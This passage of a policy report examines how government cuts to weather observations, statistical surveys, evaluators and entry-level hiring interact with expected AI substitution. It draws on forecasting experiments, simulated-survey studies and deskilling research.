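The researchers also removed the stations only when ObsCast made its forecasts, after it had learned from the full network. That network had grown from about 16,000 US temperature stations in 2018 to about 23,000 in 2024. If a country permanently cuts stations, the next model will have to learn from a sparser record. ObsCast's rain forecasts for Europe hint at the possible effect. Only about 500 European stations measured rain in the early years of the training data, and ObsCast's advantage over ECMWF's model was briefest for heavier rain. Zhao and colleagues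 think the shortage of station reports probably contributed.

Even 20 years of data can be too little to train a model. That is only about 7,300 days, and Gupta and colleagues found that HealDA partly memorised its training data instead of learning patterns that carry over to new days. They think the best remedy is more data, perhaps more than the roughly 20 years available to them. A government that stops collecting data therefore limits future models as well as tomorrow's forecast.

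A small increase in average error can also mask large increases in the cases that matter most. The ObsCast test used the first three days of each month in 2023, or 36 days, which is too few to include many dangerous storms. A data gap that raises the average temperature error by 1% might make no difference on a calm day but seriously worsen the forecast on the morning before a tornado.

Researchers also need observations to tell whether a forecast was right. Xu and colleagues used balloon measurements to check FuXiWeather2, and Zhao and colleagues tested ObsCast against about 800 US stations whose data they had withheld from the model. If a region loses its instruments, forecasts there may get worse without any change in the published error rates.

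### The US National Weather Service

The National Weather Service, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), lost about 15% of its staff in 2025 through job cuts and buyouts that the Trump administration ordered, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data*. The losses were part of a wider reduction that shrank the federal workforce by about a tenth, and AI was not the main reason for them. Pillion (2025) reported in *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs* that the service launched fewer weather balloons because it didn't have enough people.

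The case still matters for anticipatory cuts because it shows a real loss of data. A weather balloon carries sensors that measure temperature, pressure and humidity as it rises. US offices normally release balloons twice every day, according to NOAA's *Upper Air Observations*. Forecasters use the measurements to judge whether warm, moist air near the ground is likely to rise and form storms. Satellites and ground stations provide only part of that information. ObsCast's advantage in forecasting rain shrank after four to eight hours, probably because it had too little information about moisture and stability higher up.

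In March 2025 the president-elect of the American Meteorological Society compared the balloon network to the bolts in a steel building, warning that "nobody can say how many bolts you can leave out" before the structure becomes unsafe. The experiments with AI models support the comparison, since a network can lose many of its parts with little effect, and nobody has found how many it can lose before the effect becomes significant.

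On a Monday evening in April 2026, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City, and one tore through buildings in Ottawa, Kansas. The local forecast that afternoon had given no chance of tornadoes. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) reports that several weather balloon launches in the region were late or did not happen that morning, which could have contributed to the error.

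Forecasters also miss tornadoes when they have all their data, so the Kansas forecast can't prove that the cuts did harm. Researchers can't run the usual test, which is to repeat the forecast with the missing measurements included, because the balloons never flew. They could instead take days when every balloon flew, withhold the data from the same sites, and count how many storms the forecasts then miss.

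A weather service spokesperson said that "NOAA's weather model performance shows no evidence of degradation". This may well be true, since balloons are one input among many and the experiments suggest that a model's average error can increase only slightly when some inputs are removed. But the statement covers only computer models, and forecasters in local offices also read the balloon data themselves when deciding whether to warn the public.

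*NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites* (Gerard, 2026) reports that large areas from the Plains westward had no morning balloon data for months, partly because of staff shortages and partly broken facilities. Many sites launched later in the day instead. Gerard, a meteorologist who has followed the problem closely, thinks the evidence of harm to the models is mixed and probably varies from one model to another. But many forecasters told Gerard they had lost confidence in their data and in the models' output.

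That loss of confidence could also make AI forecasts less useful. When an AI model predicts an unusual storm, a forecaster has to decide whether to believe it, and a fresh balloon measurement is one of the best ways to check. Without one, the forecaster may ignore a correct warning or pass on a false one.

The service has since reversed part of the reduction. It told offices nationwide to resume launching balloons every 12 hours, as they did before the 2025 cutbacks, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches*. Morning data covered nearly the whole mainland again from 1 November 2026, about 19 months after the first reports of reduced launches. Alaska's network still has serious gaps, as far as Gerard knows. Weather systems often travel from Alaska to the rest of North America, so those gaps can affect forecasts far away, especially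 in winter.

Staffing has been slower to recover. In June 2026 the agency was reorganising and still hiring for hundreds of posts the cuts had left empty, according to *National Weather Service in 'transition' as hurricane season begins* (Harvey, 2026). CBS News reported that most of these posts were entry-level, although dozens of senior meteorologists were among those who had left. A new employee can launch a balloon after fairly short training, but it takes years of watching storms in a particular valley to learn how they behave there and when to distrust a model.

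The old network can still change. The weather service is also trying new sources, such as steerable balloons from WindBorne Systems, which could cover places where nobody launches balloons now. If these prove as good as the ordinary ones, the service might close some launch sites. It would first need to fly both kinds long enough to compare them, including during severe storms.

### Prices and jobs

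Weather models can work with missing stations because air moves according to physical laws and satellites observe almost everywhere. Economic statistics have no equivalent of either. If nobody asks a household whether anyone there is looking for work, the answer from the household next door is a poor substitute.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which measures US employment and consumer prices, lost roughly a fifth of its staff in 2025. The Census Bureau, which conducts the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, also lost staff to resignations and a hiring freeze. The survey's response rate had already fallen from about 90% in 2013 to below 70%. As at the weather service, these losses came mainly from general cuts and long-standing problems rather than from AI.

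In 2025, BLS stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Nebraska; Provo, Utah; and Buffalo, New York. It also suspended an average of about 15% of the sample in the other 72 areas because it no longer had the resources to collect it. When a price is missing, BLS estimates it from similar items in the same area if possible. Otherwise, it uses prices for less similar items or from other places. The share of estimates that used this weaker method rose from around 10% to 35% by June 2025.

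BLS expected little effect on the national inflation figure but more erratic figures for particular places and products. ObsCast's results were similar, sound on average but possibly less reliable in the details. A national average may be enough for a central bank, but a city government needs local figures to tell whether rents there are rising.

An AI system could probably make better estimates than the present rules do, for example by combining online prices, card payments and delivery data. Its developers would still need people to collect prices in shops so they could check its estimates, especially in places where few people shop online.

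### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers and companies have used language models in place of survey respondents. They give the model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Democratic, and ask it to answer as that person would. Simulating thousands of answers costs far less than conducting thousands of interviews, and nobody has to agree to be interviewed.

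In an early test published in 2023, the political scientist Lisa Argyle and co-authors gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies and asked it how each would vote. The table compares the simulated Republican share with that among the real participants.

| Election | Real participants | GPT-3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 1.3 points |
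| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 4.5 points |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 6.0 points |

The simulated voters usually chose the same party as the people they represented, which was impressive for such an early model. But the error was largest in 2020, the only one of the three elections held after GPT-3's training data ended. Official statistics need much greater accuracy. In the US household survey, a monthly change of about 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate is enough to be statistically significant, so an error of even one point would hide most of the changes the survey is designed to detect.

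AI-generated survey answers can match real averages and still misrepresent how opinions differ between groups of people. James Bisbee and co-authors asked ChatGPT to take on the characteristics of real survey participants and rate social and political groups from 0 to 100. Its average ratings were close to the real ones, but its answers varied less than the participants' did. The researchers then used both sets of answers to estimate how ratings depended on characteristics such as age and party. About 48% of the estimates based on ChatGPT's answers differed significantly from those based on the real answers, and about a third of those had the wrong direction.

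They also got significantly different results when they used the same prompt three months later. That is a serious fault in a data series. If unemployment among simulated workers rises in June, a statistician has to know whether the economy changed or the company updated its model.

Simulations improve when they use more information about each person. Joon Sung Park and co-authors held two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript to a language model. The simulated people matched their human counterparts' answers to a long social survey 69% of the time. People who took the survey again two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the simulations did about

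69 ÷ 81 ≈ 85%

as well as the people themselves. This is a strong result, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. But the researchers needed more than 2,000 hours of interviews to get it, so they had reduced the need for further questions without removing the need for respondents.

Rich data doesn't guarantee accurate simulations, either. Researchers at Columbia University created simulated versions of people who had answered more than 500 questions, then compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and those of the simulated version averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

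A better language model could reduce many of these errors, but it would still lack information about what has just happened. Suppose factories in one state began laying off workers last week. A simulated worker can reflect this only if the model receives evidence of it, such as news reports or unemployment claims. A weather model also needs today's observations, however well it was trained.

AI can still make surveys cheaper if some real answers remain. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference uses a model to predict the answers of a large group, then corrects the average with a smaller group of real respondents:

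estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) in the small group

If the model predicts that 6% of people are looking for work, but the real rate in the small group the agency interviews is half a point higher than the model predicted for that group, the agency raises its estimate to 6.5%. The better the model, the fewer real answers the agency needs for the same precision. If the agency stops interviewing altogether, it can't calculate the correction or tell whether it needs one.

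### Gaps in a series, and when to end one

After the US government shutdown of October and November 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics could recover some of the data it had missed, but not all of it. It was able to publish October's payroll figures because employers still had records of whom they had paid. It couldn't publish an unemployment rate for October, because the household survey asks what people did in a particular week, and by mid-November people would not have remembered accurately enough. October 2025 is the only month without an unemployment rate since the series began in 1948.

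The missing month also affected later price figures. BLS checks the rent of each home in its sample every six months. For the homes due in October, it carried the old rents forward, as if they hadn't changed. That made annual inflation look lower than it was until BLS visited the same homes again in April 2026. AI could have produced a better estimate than zero change, but BLS still would not have known what those tenants paid.

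A change of method can damage a data series even if no month is missing. If a weather station records an average of 12.0°C with an old thermometer and 11.7°C the next year with a new one, the weather may have cooled or the new thermometer may read lower. The station can't tell which if it has already thrown the old thermometer away. If it instead runs both for a year and the new one reads 0.3°C lower on average, it can adjust the old figures and continue the series. An AI estimate that replaces a survey also needs to run in parallel with it for a time, ideally including a recession or some other unusual period, because a model trained on ordinary times is most likely to fail then.

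Agencies can still end some data series safely. Satellite operators have retired an old microwave instrument, AMSU-B, but newer ones measure much the same thing, so AI models can learn from both. An agency can also stop asking for facts that another office already records reliably. Denmark held its last traditional census in 1970 and in 1981 compiled a complete one from its registers of people, homes and jobs. It no longer had to send everyone a form, because people kept reporting their moves and employers their staff.

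The Danish registers also make mistakes easier to repair. If a statistician discovers years later that an estimate was wrong, the underlying records still exist and someone can recalculate it. Measurements from a balloon flight, or answers that depend on a person's memory of last week, cannot be collected later, so an agency should have stronger evidence before it ends a series that relies on them. If it is unsure and short of money, it can keep a smaller sample that is spread across regions and includes the places where the AI does worst. The sample would cost less than the old series and would show when the AI estimates began to go wrong.

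## Cutting the research and evaluation bodies that would judge the substitute

A small sample of real measurements can reveal that an AI system is going wrong, but only if someone compares them with the system's output and is free to report the result. Evaluators, auditors, advisory councils, standards bodies and public research offices do this work. Most of them rarely deal with the public, so a government can cut them without making anyone wait longer for services. If it cuts them before the AI arrives, people may take years to notice that the AI does the job badly.

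### How fewer checks can look like fewer errors

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide 100,000 applications a year and gets 5% of them wrong. The number of errors it records depends on how many decisions its staff check:

recorded errors = decisions checked × error rate × share of errors the checkers recognise

If staff recheck 10,000 decisions and recognise 80% of the errors, they record 400 errors. If the office cuts its checking staff and the remaining checkers can recheck only 500 decisions, they record 20. A minister who saw only these totals would think the service had improved greatly, although 5,000 people a year would still get a wrong decision.

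Looking at the error rate instead of the total avoids that mistake, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the rate. The margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 checks and about 2 points with 500. If a software update raised the true rate from 5% to 6.5%, another 1,500 people a year would get a wrong decision, and a sample of 500 probably wouldn't be enough to detect the increase.

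Complaints reveal some of the errors that evaluators would have found. But people who receive too much money rarely complain, and many who are wrongly refused assume the office was right. A fault that affects 5,000 people a year will have affected 1,250 if evaluators find it after three months, and 15,000 if it goes unnoticed for three years.

### Dutch councils and evaluations

The Dutch plan to cut 25,000 jobs also covers many of the people who check the government's work. Stan reports that the cabinet wants to reduce its 28 permanent advisory councils and about 150 advisory committees, and to run far fewer policy evaluations than the current total of roughly 400 a year. The cabinet will set targets for the councils and committees by the end of 2026, a few months before it presents its plans for AI. Inspectorates are among the bodies that will bear most of the savings, according to Dagblad010's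 *Stevige kritiek vanuit Kamer op plan voor minder ambtenaren* (2026).

There is a good case for doing fewer evaluations. The government had told parliament that its periodic policy reviews did not always show whether a policy worked or was worth the money, according to a letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications. If many of the 400 evaluations are formalities, the cabinet could drop those and lose little.

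But the letter also explained that the reviews were weak because they often had no good evaluations of individual measures to build on. Ministers must still review each policy theme every four to seven years under a rule cited by the Tweede Kamer (2025). Unless the cabinet changes that rule, the reduction may fall mostly on the smaller evaluations that the compulsory reviews need.

Parliament is almost evenly divided over how far to cut advisory bodies. In November 2026, Keijzer and Stoffer (2026) asked for a plan to halve the tasks and staff of all such bodies in a motion titled *In de aangekondigde plannen Slagvaardige Overheid ook een plan opnemen over halvering*. It failed by 71 votes to 79. State secretary Van der Burg's party, the VVD, voted for it, and its coalition partners D66 and CDA voted against.

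Two weeks earlier, in *Het zicht op de doelmatigheid van zelfstandige bestuursorganen*, Keijzer (2026) had questioned the interior minister about the cabinet's plan to scrap another form of oversight, the auditor's report on how efficiently the government's autonomous agencies manage themselves. One of these agencies is the UWV, which pays unemployment benefits and where Darroch expects some of the job cuts to fall. The UWV could therefore lose staff partly because of what AI is expected to do, while parliament loses one way of checking how well the agency copes.

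The cabinet says it wants to keep its expertise. Two weeks before the job cuts, it wrote in a letter, 1848.nl's *Reactie op adviezen deskundige overheid* (2026), that a smaller government does not mean one with less of the core knowledge it needs. Once the targets appear, it will be clearer whether the councils and evaluators count as core knowledge.

A Dutch report from 1984 shows how useful such checks can be. In the early 1980s, the government hoped that computers would help it shrink. In 1984, state secretary Marius van Amelsvoort reported to parliament that automation had improved services but had not saved any jobs (Bos 2026, *Tuinieren met staatssecretaris Van der Burg*). Parliament learned this because the government published a yearly overview of its computing. Bos notes that Van der Burg's plans have so far set aside no money for AI tools.

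### New Zealand's digital agency

New Zealand set up its Government Digital Delivery Agency in April 2026 to lead the public sector's use of digital technology. Seven months later, while agencies were planning for the 55,000 headcount target, the Public Service Commission proposed cutting the agency's permanent roles from 158 to 113 and its fixed-term roles from 14 to one. News Wire attributes these figures to the union. Since 24 of the permanent roles were vacant, the agency might have to dismiss only about 21 permanent employees, if the others fit the remaining roles.

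The agency would also stop running services such as the government's main website and would advise other agencies instead. A review in July had found that the agency had "limited influence over key decisions on funding, design and procurement". The change could make it a better judge, because it would have no services of its own to defend. But staff learn how digital systems fail largely by running them, so an agency that only advises may slowly lose that knowledge. Consultation closed on 2 December, and the commission doesn't expect the final structure to be in place before mid-April 2027.

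### Human review at the US Agriculture Department

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called human review of AI "untenable". In October 2026 he said the department no longer had the resources for it and wanted AI tools to do the work and then "report back to us". Will reports that Rojas would let AI agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the department monitored its networks continuously.

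These security measures are sensible and would probably catch an agent that opened a database it had no reason to use, but not one that used the right database and misread a farmer's eligibility, because the network traffic would look the same. Somebody has to read the decision to find that error. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a technology adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop.

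Rojas's remark shows how cuts made for other reasons can lower the standard of proof for AI. The department lost the reviewers first, and an official then concluded that the department would have to use AI without them. Rojas was talking about IT, so the remark doesn't show that the department has stopped checking decisions about farm payments.

### The US standards institute

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops tests and measurement methods that agencies and companies use to compare AI systems. It also houses the government's AI safety body, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) reports that in February of that year the administration planned to dismiss 497 NIST employees on probation. It dismissed about 70 in March, according to press reports, though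 others left through resignation offers.

Frazier was not surprised that the safety body would shrink, since the new administration had rejected President Biden's focus on AI risks. That reason is political and unrelated to any expectation that AI will evaluate itself.

CAISI has since struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns left in less than a week, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned without giving a reason in July 2026, after three months in the job, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

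NIST still added to its testing capacity that month by launching a programme that grades AI models on unpublished data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Unpublished data make the test fairer, because a model may have seen published questions and answers during training. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). These don't include benefit claims, so an agency that wants to know whether AI can process its claims will need staff who can test it.

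### Two US research offices

In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced it was closing its Office of Research and Development, which had about 1,500 employees. It said its reorganisation and other staff cuts would save about $749 million. It moved some of the scientists to the offices that regulate chemicals and created a new science office under the agency's head.

The research office's ToxCast programme had tested thousands of chemicals on cells, and scientists use the results to build models that predict which chemicals are toxic. Good predictions could replace many slow and expensive animal tests. But when a company submits a chemical unlike any in the training data, a laboratory has to check the prediction. Moving scientists into the regulatory offices may speed up overdue reviews, but it also means they work for the managers under pressure to finish those reviews.

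Dallas Burtraw of Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, says the effects of staff cuts at federal agencies may not be apparent at first, but "when changes become necessary, then we're going to be vulnerable". That is plausible for toxicology, where harm can take decades to appear.

In February 2025 DOGE cancelled 89 contracts at the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm, which the government valued at $881 million. In March the department dismissed about 90% of the institute's staff. The cancelled contracts included work for the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews the evidence on teaching methods and products for schools. In June the department told a court that it planned to restart about 20 contracts, including one to keep the clearinghouse's website running.

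Schools have particular trouble judging AI by its immediate results. Hamsa Bastani and co-authors ran a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, some of whom could use a chatbot based on GPT-4 while practising mathematics. These students solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without it, but scored 17% lower on the exam that followed, where nobody could use AI. A school that looked only at practice scores could have bought this chatbot without noticing the harm. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided it.

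The EPA justified the closure by citing savings and its core legal duties, and officials described the education contracts as waste. The reported reasons in the Dutch, New Zealand and US cases do not include an expectation that AI would take over the evaluators' work. The Dutch plan comes closest because it includes both more AI and fewer evaluations, but Stan and Darroch describe these as separate measures. When AI came up in a parliamentary debate on 1 December, members discussed using it to reduce civil servants' workload, according to Dagblad010's *Kamer wil slagvaardige overheid, wat dat betekent niet duidelijk* (2026). On this evidence, governments are cutting evaluators for other reasons, but doing so makes it harder to find out whether the cuts they made elsewhere in anticipation of AI are working.

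### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1995 the US Congress closed a body of this kind, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it had created in 1972 to advise its members on the likely effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the office. By the end it had about 140 permanent staff, cost about $22 million a year and had published some 750 reports. In 1994, for example, it examined the Social Security Administration's plan to equip its offices with networks of desktop computers.

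Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 after promising a smaller government, and their leaders argued that Congress should cut its own budget first. They also said OTA duplicated the work of other bodies and that its studies, which often took more than a year, arrived too late to affect votes. Some thought it biased, partly because it had cast doubt on President Reagan's missile defence programme in reports in the 1980s. But a Republican, Amo Houghton, led the attempt to save it.

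Members of Congress were supposed to get the advice that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had given them from the Congressional Research Service, GAO, the National Academies of Sciences or scientists they contacted themselves. These sources already existed, while many AI replacements are not yet ready when staff leave. But nobody had shown that they could do OTA's job, and Congress cut GAO's budget by about a quarter over the next two years. The National Academies usually recommend one course of action, whereas OTA set out several and explained the likely consequences of each.

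Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. The House rejected a proposal to do so in 2018. House appropriators approved $6 million the following year, but Congress left the money out of the final budget. GAO had meanwhile begun assessing technologies, starting with a trial study of biometrics in 2002, and in 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology team. Much of OTA's work therefore resumed about 24 years after the office closed. Nobody has measured how much harm the gap did, because that would require knowing which laws Congress would have written differently.

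### Using AI to review AI

Defenders of today's cuts can argue, as Congress could not in 1995, that AI can do much of the evaluating. It can check every one of the benefits office's 100,000 decisions against the rules and flag the doubtful ones, while human checkers read only a sample and get tired. It can also search the research literature, analyse interviews and draft a report in hours. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and co-authors found that when GPT-4 judged which of two chatbot answers was better, it agreed with human experts about 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. Models have improved greatly since then.

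If AI works as expected, a government could produce 400 evaluations with far fewer people, or 400 much better ones. AI is strongest where someone can confirm the answer, for example by running a program or redoing a calculation. A decision about whether a parent is fit to care for a child is harder to check that way.

A reviewing AI can also share the weaknesses of the AI it reviews. The share of decisions that stay wrong after review is

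remaining error = error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

If a system gets 5% of decisions wrong and its reviewer misses a fifth of those errors, 1% of decisions stay wrong. If the reviewer misses three-fifths because it misreads the same rule as the system, 3% stay wrong, and the error rate measured by the review is only 2%. Elliot Kim and co-authors found in 2025 that when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. Using a reviewer model from another company helps less than one might hope, because models from different companies also made many of the same mistakes.

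A small number of human experts who know the work well can correct for this by rechecking a random sample of the AI's reviews, including cases it passed. AI could therefore replace much of the labour of evaluation, provided the government keeps these experts.

Using AI doesn't make an evaluation independent. Someone still decides what to ask, which cases to include and whether to publish the answer. The Dutch government has conceded, in another paper in Officiële bekendmakingen, that policymakers may have little incentive to examine their own policies critically. A ministry that runs its own AI reviewer can reword the question until it gets the result it wants. An outside council could use the same AI without that temptation.

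An evaluator also needs access to records that an agency might prefer to withhold. The US Government Accountability Office could list the Internal Revenue Service's stalled AI projects because the law entitles it to agency records, whereas an AI reviewer has only the files someone gives it.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why legal powers matter too. The tax authority had used a self-learning model to select applications for extra checks, and one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated and found in 2020 that the tax authority had used nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. If the tax authority had asked an AI reviewer whether the model was working as designed, the answer could well have been yes, because the use of nationality was part of the design.

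Under Dutch law the Data Protection Authority also counts as an advisory council, according to 1848.nl's *Overzicht geraamde uitgaven aan adviescolleges die adviseren over beleid en wetgeving 2026-2031* (2026). European law requires the Netherlands to have such an authority, so the cabinet can't abolish it, but most of the other councils lack that protection. The cabinet could let these councils use AI to do the same work with fewer staff and keep their independence and access to information. Closing them and leaving the ministries to run the AI would save more, but the ministries would then be judging their own systems.

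## How skills decline among the staff who stay, and why fewer successors are trained

An office that uses AI to review AI still needs some people who know the work well enough to recheck it. Those people can lose their skill even if they stay on the payroll. Deskilling affects both experienced staff, who lose practice, and new staff, who may never learn the work. An employer that also hires fewer beginners will have too few experts when the current ones retire.

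These losses appear at different speeds. A doctor's attention may slip within months, while a shortage of senior tax auditors could take ten years to become obvious.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. The operator therefore faces the hardest situations without the daily practice that used to prepare people for them.

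Bainbridge also pointed out that people's attention fades after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. An operator who does notice a fault needs time to work out what the plant has been doing. The first operators of an automated plant often cope because they once ran it by hand, but their successors never did. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

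In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The aircraft could still fly, but the pilots let it stall, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

If AI settles the easy claims in a benefits office and passes on the rest, experienced caseworkers get more practice at hard cases, but beginners lose the easy claims they used to learn on. If AI decides every claim and people step in only when it breaks down, experienced caseworkers lose practice too.

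### Doctors who got used to AI

Colonoscopy is one of the few fields where researchers have tested whether experts get worse after working with AI. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth in the colon that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this share at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen.

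After its introduction, the AI ran on only some days. The main comparison used only examinations without AI, 795 from the three months before the introduction and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the fall remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

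Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would be a change of habit more than a loss of knowledge. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognize an adenoma.

Because the study compared two periods, anything else that changed between them could explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this heavier workload could be responsible instead of the AI. The researchers also did not know the reason for the examination for 37% of patients, so they could not fully check whether the later patients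 were less likely to have adenomas.

The results of the examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. Earlier randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about eight percentage points, so something other than AI may have lowered detection in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors in them were already doing worse than usual without it.

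A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after their use of AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

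| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the periods before and after AI. This is reassuring, but the trial can't exclude a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, a fall of about five percentage points is within the margin of error. The less experienced doctors might have improved more without AI, and the trial had no comparison group to test this.

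The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it. A doctor who expects AI to be back tomorrow may look less carefully today than one who knows it is gone. If this explains the difference, the risk is greatest in places that usually use AI but must occasionally work without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI. With a later trial pointing the other way, the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse is weak so far. But neither study followed doctors who had relied on AI for many years.

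### Programmers who learned with AI

The evidence about learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who uses AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a code library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

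Programmers who had used AI scored 50% on the quiz on average, compared with 67% for those who hadn't, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the research. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. A typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for a programmer with AI. Fixing those errors probably taught the group without AI much of what the quiz tested.

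The average covers people who used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

| What the programmers did | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
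| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed the work to AI | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The programmers who asked for explanations learned about as much as those who had no AI, or more. But these groups were tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions and would have done well anyway. Still, the pattern matches the school trial in Turkey, where a chatbot that gave hints did far less harm than one that gave answers.

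An hour with an unfamiliar tool is also a poor model of a career. Nobody in the experiment needed Trio for a job, and a programmer who used it for a year would meet many more errors and learn from some of them. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents that carry out the whole task to reduce learning further, which is plausible because users have even less reason to read the code. But today's agents are much better at debugging than GPT-4o was, so programmers may need debugging, the skill that suffered most, less often.

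*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period but is not an experiment. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for signs of AI use in their practice records. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement. This pattern did not appear among users who had been on teams for two major competitions that ban AI. Among newer users who reached the main university competition, those who had shifted more towards AI tended to do better when working without it.

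One explanation is that some people practised with AI while others used it instead of practising, and most of the people admitted to the competitions had practised. The records can't prove this, because the researchers had to infer who used AI. But the explanation suggests that a test without AI can identify people who have learned the work, even when everyone's work with AI looks equally good.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that companies collect a great deal of data on how employees use AI and how much they produce, but much less on whether they are learning. The paper does not claim that AI is already damaging learning on a large scale. Nobody knows whether it is, because experiments measure learning only in small groups, and company records cover millions of people but don't measure learning. A department could check its own staff's skills by giving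 them a few cases to decide without AI each year and comparing the results with earlier years.

### Fewer beginners

People can't learn a job if nobody hires them to do it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked employment among several million US workers up to June 2026, using records from the payroll company ADP. It divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, and the two most exposed groups include software developers and customer service staff.

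Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in those two groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers who started out in exposed jobs, there were 89 at the end, and there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace:

89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81

This is a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall came from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, since young people already in those jobs were not losing them more often than before. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them.

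Several things besides AI changed in these years. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which could have stopped companies from hiring. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the jobs most and least exposed to AI stayed at about 18 percentage points. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely. By late 2022, however, it had returned to about its relative position of 2018 and 2019, and it then fell about 17 points further.

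Education is harder to rule out. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap shrank from 18 points to nine. Perhaps the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or demand for graduates weakened for some other reason. But AI may be best at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect.

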